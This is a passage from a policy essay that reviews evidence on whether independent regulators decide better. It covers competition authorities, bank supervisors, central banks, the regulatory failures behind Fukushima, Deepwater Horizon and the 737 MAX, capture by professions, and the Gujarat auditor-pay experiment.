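The link was also weak among the 16 regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti compared. Older agencies tended to be freer from politicians, and agencies that were active in European networks of regulators tended to be freer from industry. The comparison also suggests that independence from one side may come with dependence on the other, which would be a problem for a dam agency that needs independence from both.

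Giving an agency more formal independence can even attract political interference. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 senior appointees at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. The share with ties to a governing party was 14% in the fifth of cases with the least formal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. After adjusting for the country, the agency's size and other factors, he estimated that the chance of appointing someone with such ties rose from 3% at the lowest level of formal independence to 26% at the highest.

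He attributes this to politicians taking more care over who runs an agency when they can't give it orders. This is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's result, since a statute that protects an agency's head from dismissal can also give politicians more reason to appoint an ally. But party ties don't prove that an appointee does what the party wants, and the study didn't cover the agencies' decisions.

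### Thirty countries' competition authorities

Koop and Hanretty's later study is the most direct test of whether formal independence improves an agency's work. It covers competition authorities, which investigate cartels and review mergers, in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. Most of these countries already had market economies when they set up these authorities.

They scored each authority's statute on 18 features of independence, such as the length of board members' terms and the grounds for dismissing them. They separately scored 11 duties to account to politicians, such as submitting an annual plan. They measured quality using the star ratings of the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. It surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and combines their answers with its own staff's judgement.

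Their statistical model, an ordered probit, treats the stars as steps on a hidden scale of quality, so it doesn't assume that going from two stars to three is as big an improvement as going from three to four. In their preferred version,

quality = 0.76 × independence − 0.70 × accountability + other factors + country effect + chance.

The model estimates an authority's chance of earning at least four stars for quality, based on its independence and other factors, including staff numbers, legal powers and how effective the country's government is in general. An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance. Moving its independence into the top fifth raised the chance to just over 40%, a bigger increase than the model predicts from adding 100 staff.

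The 95% interval for the independence coefficient runs from about 0.3 to 1.2, so the effect could be modest or very large. Individual authorities also differ widely from the overall pattern.

| Authority | Formal independence score | First rating (stars) | Last rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, from 2013 | 2.17 | 3 | 3 |
| Italy | 1.66 | 4 | 3.5 |
| United States (FTC) | 1.52 | 4.5 | 5 |
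| France, from 2009 | −0.09 | 4 | 5 |
| Denmark | −1.43 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Germany | −1.44 | 4 | 5 |
| Poland, from 2007 | −3.52 | 2.5 | 3 |

The German authority has one of the best ratings in the study, although its statute is one of the weaker ones. Its reputation and the country's legal culture may protect it better than any clause about dismissal would.

A more serious problem is that the rating may partly measure independence. The *Global Competition Review* gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including those against former state companies and governments that distort competition. An authority that ministers don't control can pursue such cases more easily, so it may get a better rating even if its economic analysis is no better. The lawyers who answer the survey may also prefer an active authority because its cases bring them work.

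About one in seven of the experts the publication identified replied to the survey, and nobody outside the publication can check how closely they agreed with one another. The ratings correlate only moderately, at about 0.4, with business executives' assessments of competition in their countries. They also barely change from year to year, so the study's 315 yearly ratings contain much less information than 315 independent ratings would.

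Koop and Hanretty left out authorities that sit inside a ministry because too few of them had ratings. The study therefore compares more independent agencies with less independent ones. A government using it to choose between an agency and a ministry has to assume that the same trend extends to ministries.

### Duties to account

Koop and Hanretty expected authorities to do better work if they had more duties to account to politicians. They also expected these duties to make independence more useful by discouraging laziness and abuse, but they found neither effect. Moving an average authority into the top fifth for accountability lowered its chance of a four-star rating from 20% to 11.6%. The 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero, and the effect stopped being statistically significant when they used a simpler scoring method, so the safest reading is that these duties didn't help.

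The duties mostly concern annual plans, budgets and reports, which take up staff time. Koop and Hanretty also suggest that an agency may start to anticipate what politicians want to hear, which would let political influence back in. If so, farmers who want the dam agency to answer to parliament could get a less independent agency and no better decisions.

None of the 11 duties requires an authority to publish its reasons for a particular decision, so the study didn't test whether that kind of duty improves decisions. Psychological experiments that Koop and Hanretty cite suggest that people process information more carefully when they expect to have to justify themselves. A duty to explain each finding about a dam might therefore improve the findings even if an annual plan would not. Accountability may also be worth having for democratic reasons, even if it makes decisions somewhat worse.

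### Bank supervisors

Bad loans are a more objective measure of success than experts' star ratings, because they don't depend on what experts think of the supervisor. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) covers more than 3,000 banks in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019. After reforms that gave supervisors more independence, banks held a smaller share of bad loans and their returns became less volatile. Using data on individual banks reduces the risk of reverse causation, because trouble at one bank is less likely than a national crisis to prompt a reform.

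The researchers later extended their index of independence to 98 countries and tested it on more than 2,500 banks in 69 of them. According to their summary for the World Bank, the link between independence and fewer bad loans held for large and small banks, with or without political connections. The link was stronger where the central bank supervised banks and statistically weaker during crises. More independence could do harm where supervisors had very strong powers, possibly because banks then had more reason to capture them. Like most such indices, this one measures only the independence set out in statutes.

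In the 2020 version, bank lending also fell after the reforms. The researchers think independent supervisors may be stricter, and they found no loss of profitability or efficiency. But a supervisor that set a lower threshold for intervening would produce the same pattern, with fewer bad loans and fewer good ones. Someone would have to count the sound borrowers whom banks turned away to know whether independent supervisors judge better or are only more cautious.

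Other research is less favourable. Koetter, Roszbach and Spagnolo (2014), in *Financial Stability and Central Bank Governance*, surveyed central banks and found that many features of their governance were uncorrelated with the fragility of the banking system. Dividing supervision among several bodies also did not explain credit risk before or during the financial crisis.

Whether independence helps may depend on how a country divides power. Jordana and Rosas (2014), in *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, studied banking crises in 81 countries and found that independent regulators reduced the risk of a crisis where one party or a president held most of the power. Independence had no effect where power was divided, as in the United States. They argue that a government that needs many people's consent can't easily make an impulsive decision,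 so it gains less from handing decisions to an independent regulator.

Divided power also makes it harder to punish a negligent agency. In *When do autonomous banking regulators promote stability?*, Jordana and Rosas argue that regulators are most tempted to neglect their work where their independence is hard to take away. Hanretty and Koop found that agencies are freer in practice where more political actors can block a decision. Together, the studies suggest that the countries where agency independence is most secure may also have the least need for it.

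However, crises are a crude outcome measure. Fraccaroli and colleagues object that a list of crises leaves out the ones a good supervisor prevented. Jordana and Rosas did not observe how hard regulators worked, so their explanation about negligence is also only an inference from the pattern of crises.

Governments have been slow to act on the favourable findings. Bank Underground's *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (2025) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 80% of countries give bank supervisors too little independence.

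### Inflation, telephone charges and budget forecasts

The best-known evidence concerns central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks had the highest independence scores, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, where the scores were lowest. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to do little harm to either.

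But German voters hated inflation for historical reasons, which might explain both the independent central bank and the stable prices. Ennser-Jedenastik notes that the link between independence and lower inflation depends on which countries and years researchers choose. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found that researchers and journals had tended to favour results showing an effect, though some effect remained after they corrected for this. Newer indices cover far more countries. Davide Romelli's 2022 index covers 154, but it still scores independence from laws.

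Thomas Drechsel (2024) tried to measure political pressure on the Federal Reserve. He counted American presidents' personal contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's push for lower interest rates to work out which contacts involved pressure. He estimates that pressure raised prices for years and had no lasting effect on output. This evidence bears more directly on whether independence improves decisions than a score of a central bank's legal independence does, although it relies heavily on one president.

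Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) studied what new telephone companies in 15 EU countries had to pay to use the established company's network between 1997 and 2003. Charges were higher where the state owned more of the established company, but a more independent regulator reduced this effect. Like the dam owner, a government that owns shares in a telephone company bears the cost of a decision against it. The study therefore supports independence where theory most strongly recommends it. Its weakness is its measure of independence, which, as Koop and Hanretty point out, counts a duty to report as a loss of independence. A low charge also isn't necessarily the right one, since it can discourage companies from building networks.

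Budget forecasting is closer to deciding whether a trigger has fired, and anyone can check a forecast a year or two later. Optimistic forecasts weakened the American deficit trigger of the 1980s. Fiscal councils are independent bodies that check governments' budgets and forecasts. Roel Beetsma and colleagues (2019) found that European countries with such councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and complied better with their budget rules. But the councils may not have caused these differences. Governments that want to control their deficits are more likely to create a strong council, and many European countries created theirs as part of a wider tightening of budget rules after the debt crisis.

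### Almost nothing on safety

Researchers have done almost no cross-country studies of whether more independent nuclear, aviation or dam regulators prevent more accidents. Hanretty and Koop's data include regulators of food, medicines and the environment, but their study measures only how independent those regulators are. In a 2010 review of the field, Gilardi and Maggetti called the effect of independence on regulators' performance "a largely unanswered question". Later work on competition and banking has done little to answer it for safety.

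Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from accident records whether independent regulators prevent them. Suppose half of 30 countries have independent regulators, and that independence halves each country's yearly risk of a major accident, from 1% to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the countries without independent regulators would expect three accidents in total and the others one and a half. There would still be about a one in three chance that the countries with independent regulators had at least as many accidents as the rest. Researchers could study near misses or inspection results instead, but a stricter regulator may simply find and record more of them.

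These statistics come from other fields. They are reasonable evidence for an independent safety regulator where the problem is the same, as when a government has money in the firm it regulates. They are weaker evidence where the result depends on features of monetary policy, such as a single target that everyone can observe every month.

### Running a policy and making one finding

The public judges a central bank by the average result of thousands of decisions, but a dam's trigger may fire only once in 30 years. An agency that performs well on average won't necessarily decide well on that day, when the pressure is greatest, and the weaker banking result during crises is a reason to doubt that it would.

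The competition study also leaves out the bodies that most resemble one making a single yes-or-no determination from someone else's readings. It relies on ratings from the *Global Competition Review*, which focuses on monitoring and investigation and so doesn't rate bodies that only decide cases another authority brings to them, such as Canada's Competition Tribunal.

Independence may also help less with a single determination than with ongoing supervision. A supervisor with secure tenure has years to build expertise and convince banks that it will be strict. A panel that meets once to judge one wall doesn't have that time, though it may still be free of the owner's interest in keeping the water.

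### A comparison that would settle it

A useful test would have two bodies apply the same trigger to the same cases. Suppose a ministry and an independent agency each assessed 300 dams from identical readings, and they disagreed only on 40 reservoirs, which the agency would lower and the ministry would leave full. If 10 of those 40 dams are failing, the agency has made 30 false alarms at a cost of $600 million, and the ministry has made 10 misses at a cost of $1 billion. If only five are failing, the agency's errors cost $700 million and the ministry's cost $500 million. The agency does better if more than one in six of the disputed dams are failing, the same 16.7% threshold as before.

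Draining 40 reservoirs for a study would be impractical, but the same design would work for triggers with less drastic consequences, such as closing a restaurant kitchen or taking an unsafe lorry off the road. In those cases, a thorough inspection can establish the truth within a day.

But a ministry is under no pressure to get an answer wrong when the answer has no consequences. To test independence as well as skill, a government would have to assign cases at random to the ministry or the independent body, make their findings binding, and later check a random sample of both kinds of finding. It would also have to announce the assignments years ahead, because much of the benefit is supposed to come from owners repairing their walls when they expect a strict decider. The Gujarat experiment on pollution inspections shows that a regulator will sometimes agree to random assignment.

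The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* may provide a rougher test. Many American agencies have lost their protection from dismissal, while the Federal Reserve has kept its own and the head of the FDA never had any. Researchers could compare how the three groups' decisions change. They would have to account for the President's dismissals of commissioners, which began more than a year before the ruling, and for changes in budgets, staff and policies over the same period.

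## Regulators that were independent on paper before major disasters

Major accidents are too rare for good statistics, so people who argue about safety regulators usually cite a few disasters that official inquiries have examined in detail. Three of the best known are the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each case the law made a public agency responsible for safety. The agency was legally separate from the company but failed to stop it in time.

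### Fukushima Daiichi

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) decided whether reactors met safety standards. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2006 a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, tightened its guidelines on earthquakes and tsunamis, and NISA told power companies to reassess their existing plants.

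Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, considered the plant safe against a tsunami of about 6 metres. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 a government panel estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would strike somewhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast within 30 years, and about a 6% chance for any one stretch of it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could send a 15.7-metre wave to the plant. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and did not build any new defences. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator, NISA, on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of roughly that height cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down.

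A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity there. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions. TEPCO was supposed to finish reassessing the plant's safety by June 2009, but postponed this until 2016 with NISA's tacit agreement. NISA therefore put off deciding whether the plant was safe against a large tsunami, which had the same effect as wrongly deciding that it was.

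The Nuclear Safety Commission had also considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout. It told the power companies that they did not need to prepare for one, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. The parliamentary commission had to use its legal powers to obtain evidence of this exchange. It blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and said the regulators' lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture.

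A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. NISA did not insist that TEPCO complete its tasks on time. The alternative is to set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it.

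### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, approved offshore drilling, inspected the rigs, and collected the government's income from leases and royalties. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill as saying that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982.

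In April 2010, BP was preparing to seal its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico until production began. The crew on the Deepwater Horizon checked the seal with a negative-pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for oil or gas flowing in. They saw worrying readings but decided the well was sound. The blowout killed 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days.

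MMS approved BP's plan for closing the well on the day BP submitted it. According to the commission's findings, as reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), no rule required a negative-pressure test or described how to carry one out, and MMS had no detailed requirements for testing the cement. MMS therefore left the most important judgment, whether the well was sealed, to BP and its contractors.

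MMS knew of some dangers, because studies prepared for it had warned about blowout preventers, the valves meant to shut a well in an emergency. Its inspectors probably could not have recognised others. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a commission staff paper that criticised their outdated training, their closeness to the industry and a shortage of resources. The Arctic research consortium ARCUS notes that the agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. The commission also blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stricter rules and better funding.

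### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the 737 MAX met safety rules. Much of the checking was done by "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who could act for the FAA. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

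The aircraft's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions when Boeing kept important information from the FAA:

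- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
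- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.
- In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

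Boeing broke no rule by keeping some of this information to itself, but the committee argues that it should have had a duty to pass it on.

The FAA knew much more when it made its next decision, after the first crash in October 2018. It told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In December it estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the problem. Because those crashes were spread over several decades and thousands of aircraft, the risk in any one month looked small. But the FAA had assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

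### Five ways to influence a regulator

| Mechanism | Fukushima | Deepwater Horizon | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual mandate | NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | MMS collected oil revenue | Congress had ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996 |
| Industry's data and staff | TEPCO calculated the height of the wave | Companies chose how to test their wells | Boeing employees did most of the checks |
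| Career moves | Former ministry officials took jobs with power companies | An inspector checked a company's platforms while negotiating a job there | The FAA's head of aviation safety had come from the industry's trade association |
| Shared outlook | Regulators and companies thought a long blackout too unlikely to plan for | Many inspectors had worked on the platforms they inspected | FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers |
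| Budget pressure | Not a main finding | Funding stayed flat as drilling grew | Delegation let the FAA manage with fewer staff |

These mechanisms need different remedies. Splitting an agency removes a dual mandate but doesn't help the new safety agency understand an oil well. The FAA had lost its promotional duty two decades before it certified the 737 MAX, so a dual mandate in law can't explain that failure. A ban on moving to the industry would stop inspectors from favoring a company in the hope of a job there, but could also make it harder to hire people who understand the equipment.

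Shared outlook is the hardest to detect, because an official who honestly agrees with the company behaves much like one who wants a job there. In a draft FAA survey that the House committee obtained, 56% of the staff who certify aircraft thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and affecting safety. Boeing's own 2016 survey found that 39% of the authorised representatives who replied had felt "undue pressure". The surveys show widespread pressure, but not which decisions it changed.

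### When a failure counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, sets a demanding test for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. A bad decision that suits the industry meets only part of the test, since ignorance or a lack of staff could also have produced it.

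Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but the industry has reduced its value.

Fukushima comes closest to passing. One way to define the public interest is by the threshold rule for false alarms and misses. Suppose a sea wall able to hold back the wave would have cost ¥100 billion. The government later put the cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion, so the wall was worth building if the chance of such a wave was above about 0.5%. If only a quarter of that damage had been foreseeable, the threshold would have been 1.9%. Even someone who gave the government panel a one in three chance of being right should have put the risk over 30 years at about 2%.

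NISA's delays also suited TEPCO. The power companies had lobbied against stricter rules, partly because they feared interruptions and lawsuits, and they wrote the justification for ignoring long blackouts. This is good evidence that they intended to weaken regulation and acted to do so. NISA's lack of expertise doesn't rule out capture, because it made officials depend on the companies they were supposed to check.

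The case against MMS is weaker. In a chapter of the same book, Christopher Carrigan argues that its attention to production and revenue reflected what politicians, and much of the public, wanted from it. The agency may have obeyed its elected superiors rather than the oil companies. The University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011) quotes Bob Graham, a co-chair of the presidential commission, as saying that regulators had lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high standards. A lack of capacity is a resource problem, and while a lack of will could be capture, the missing rule on pressure tests may just mean that nobody at MMS had seen the need for one.

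The industry opposed stricter safety rules for years, so it may have captured the politicians who set the agency's budget. But the commission also described a lot of ordinary error in the blowout itself. Its testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee describes separate risks, oversights and mistakes that combined. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, one of the commission's main conclusions was that mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean were the immediate causes.

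The House committee calls the FAA's failure over the 737 MAX "regulatory capture", but much of its evidence shows that Boeing concealed information. An agency that approves an aircraft because the manufacturer hid a danger has been deceived rather than captured. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The better evidence for capture is that FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, on the rudder cable of the MAX and on lightning protection for the 787. Neither decision caused the crashes, but together they suggest the pattern that the test requires.

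### The regulators that had no disaster

All three agencies relied on the industry's data, but that doesn't show that this reliance caused the disasters. Suppose that 160 out of 200 safety regulators rely on such data, and every regulator has a 2% chance of a major disaster in ten years. There would be, on average, 3.2 disasters among the 160 and 0.8 among the other 40. Four in five disasters would then involve a regulator that relied on the industry's data, even though this made no difference to the risk.

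Studying only disasters can be misleading. An inquiry that looks only at the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, can't show that delegating certification work to manufacturers usually fails. The FAA has delegated such work for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record doesn't show that delegation is safe, and the House committee thinks it made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

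Inquiries find warnings partly because they look for them. The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes collected about 600,000 pages of records. A similar search of the records on aircraft that never crashed would probably turn up ignored warnings too. Someone would have to read those records to judge whether the warnings about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, were unusual.

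The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. It shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. The same regulator, NISA, oversaw both plants, so its weakness can't explain why only Fukushima Daiichi melted down. But because NISA was weak, residents' safety depended on how careful each plant's owner was.

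Carrigan's later book, *Structured to Fail?* (2017), compares performance ratings across US federal agencies rather than selecting agencies that had disasters. It finds that regulators with non-regulatory duties tended to be rated lower. The ratings came from the White House budget office, so they are a rough measure of safety at best, but they give some support to the complaint about dual mandates.

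### Capture by a profession

Groups other than the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. Established firms may want it to keep out new rivals, and a profession may want it to protect the profession's income. The resulting errors are often false alarms rather than misses.

North Carolina prohibits practising dentistry without a licence, and the state's dental board decides whether someone has done so. Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Many dentists earned good money from whitening teeth, and from about 2003 shops and salons began to offer the service for less. The law didn't specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses to stop, often warning that they were committing a crime, and the businesses left the market.

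In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it. According to the Court, few of the dentists' complaints mentioned harm to customers, and most were about low prices. This case meets Carpenter and Moss's test more easily than any of the three disasters, because the people who gained from the finding also voted on it. The board's freedom from day-to-day control by elected politicians made matters worse in this case.

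A campaign group could influence a regulator in a similar way, for example by supplying most of the regulator's outside advisers or threatening to sue over every approval. Carpenter and Moss define capture as the work of the regulated industry, but their three-part test applies equally well to a campaign group. Showing that the group wanted a strict decision and got one would not prove capture, since the evidence may have justified that decision.

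### What the reforms changed

None of the three agencies was fully independent. NISA and MMS were part of ministries with an interest in production, and the President can dismiss the head of the FAA. The disasters therefore provide little evidence against agencies that are free of both politicians and industry. Fukushima is good evidence against placing the deciding body in a ministry that promotes the industry, and Deepwater Horizon is weaker evidence against the same arrangement. The 737 MAX is mainly evidence against letting the company's employees decide without a duty to report what they know.

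Japan made the biggest change when it replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister appoints the authority's five members with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It can apply new standards to old plants, which NISA had no clear power to do. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. In November 2024 the authority refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new standards, and it was costly for the owner. It is harder to judge whether the refusal was correct, because "could not rule out" implies a very low threshold for refusal.

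The authority still depends on the companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly for the safety review of its Hamaoka plant. The authority had learned of the problem from a whistleblower, and it suspended the review.

In the United States, the Interior Department separated revenue, leasing and safety into three agencies by October 2011, and new rules required negative-pressure tests. The co-chairs of the presidential oil-spill commission complained that the reorganised divisions would still answer to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission had also asked for a more independent safety office and enough pay to attract good technical staff, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011). Where inspectors can't interpret a pressure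 test, higher pay would help more than reorganisation.

A law passed in December 2020 responded to Boeing's silence by requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. It also restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA separately took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

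In September 2025 the FAA returned part of that job to Boeing, which now issues certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said that sharing the work would free its inspectors to watch the production line. Inspecting finished aircraft is separate from approving a design, so the change didn't give Boeing back the decisions that went wrong with MCAS. In October the FAA let Boeing raise MAX production from 38 to 42 aircraft a month.

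In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself at the time, but its inspectors could not see missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall.

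## Assessors chosen and paid by those they assess

Governments seldom have enough inspectors to check everything themselves, so many laws require companies to hire a private assessor. An accountant checks the books, a laboratory tests the waste water, or an engineer certifies the dam. In the bond market this arrangement is called "issuer-pays", because the company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. The assessor is legally separate from the company and may know more than a government inspector, but its next contract depends on the company it is judging.

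### How honest opinions produce a biased report

A dam owner asks three engineers how likely it is that the wall is failing. They study the same readings and estimate 10%, 20% and 30%. The average, 20%, is the best estimate available, and it is above the 16.7% threshold for lowering the reservoir. But the owner hears each opinion before paying for one, then buys and publishes only the 10% report, a practice called shopping. Although no engineer has lied, the town sees a figure that is half the best estimate, and the owner does not lower the reservoir.

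The bias grows as assessors disagree more. If honest estimates follow a bell curve centred on 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the lowest of three will average about 11.5%. With a standard deviation of one point, it will average 19.2%, so shopping around makes little difference. The published figure falls below 16.7% on average once the standard deviation exceeds about four points. Residents could correct for this if they knew how many engineers the owner had consulted, but the owner has no reason to tell them.

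Shopping does even more damage when the assessor answers only yes or no. If each engineer independently has a 30% chance of wrongly passing a failing wall, an owner who can try up to three engineers raises the chance of a false pass from 30% to 66%.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, writing for CEPR, a network of economists, use the same reasoning to explain why credit ratings became badly inflated only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. Agencies gave nearly identical ratings to simple bonds, so issuers published them all to reassure investors. When banks began selling complicated bundles of mortgages, the agencies' honest views diverged, and issuers could gain by picking the best rating.

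Assessors can also change their opinions to win work, which is called catering. The engineer who believes the figure is 20% may suspect that a competitor will say 10%. If the job brings a profit of $200,000, and being caught understating the figure would cost $5 million in future work, understating it is profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 4%. Few dams collapse, so the chance of being caught may well be below 4%.

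A rule that the owner must publish every opinion it obtains would stop the owner from shopping for a favorable one, but would not stop engineers from catering to its wishes. If the two more worried engineers both cut their estimates to 10%, the owner can publish all three reports and still mislead the town.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore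 probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
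- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors at these plants had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

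The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. But auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

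About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. More truthful audits gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution, because the regulator reserved its severe penalties mainly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

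The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that this rule had an effect of its own. But accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else could have caused the rise.

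Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors. The method also requires finding out the truth quickly, which is possible when a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions within a fortnight, but not when the question is whether a company will repay a ten-year bond.

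### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale whose top grade is AAA. Ratings often serve as triggers. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated "investment grade" or better, so a downgrade below that level can force them to sell.

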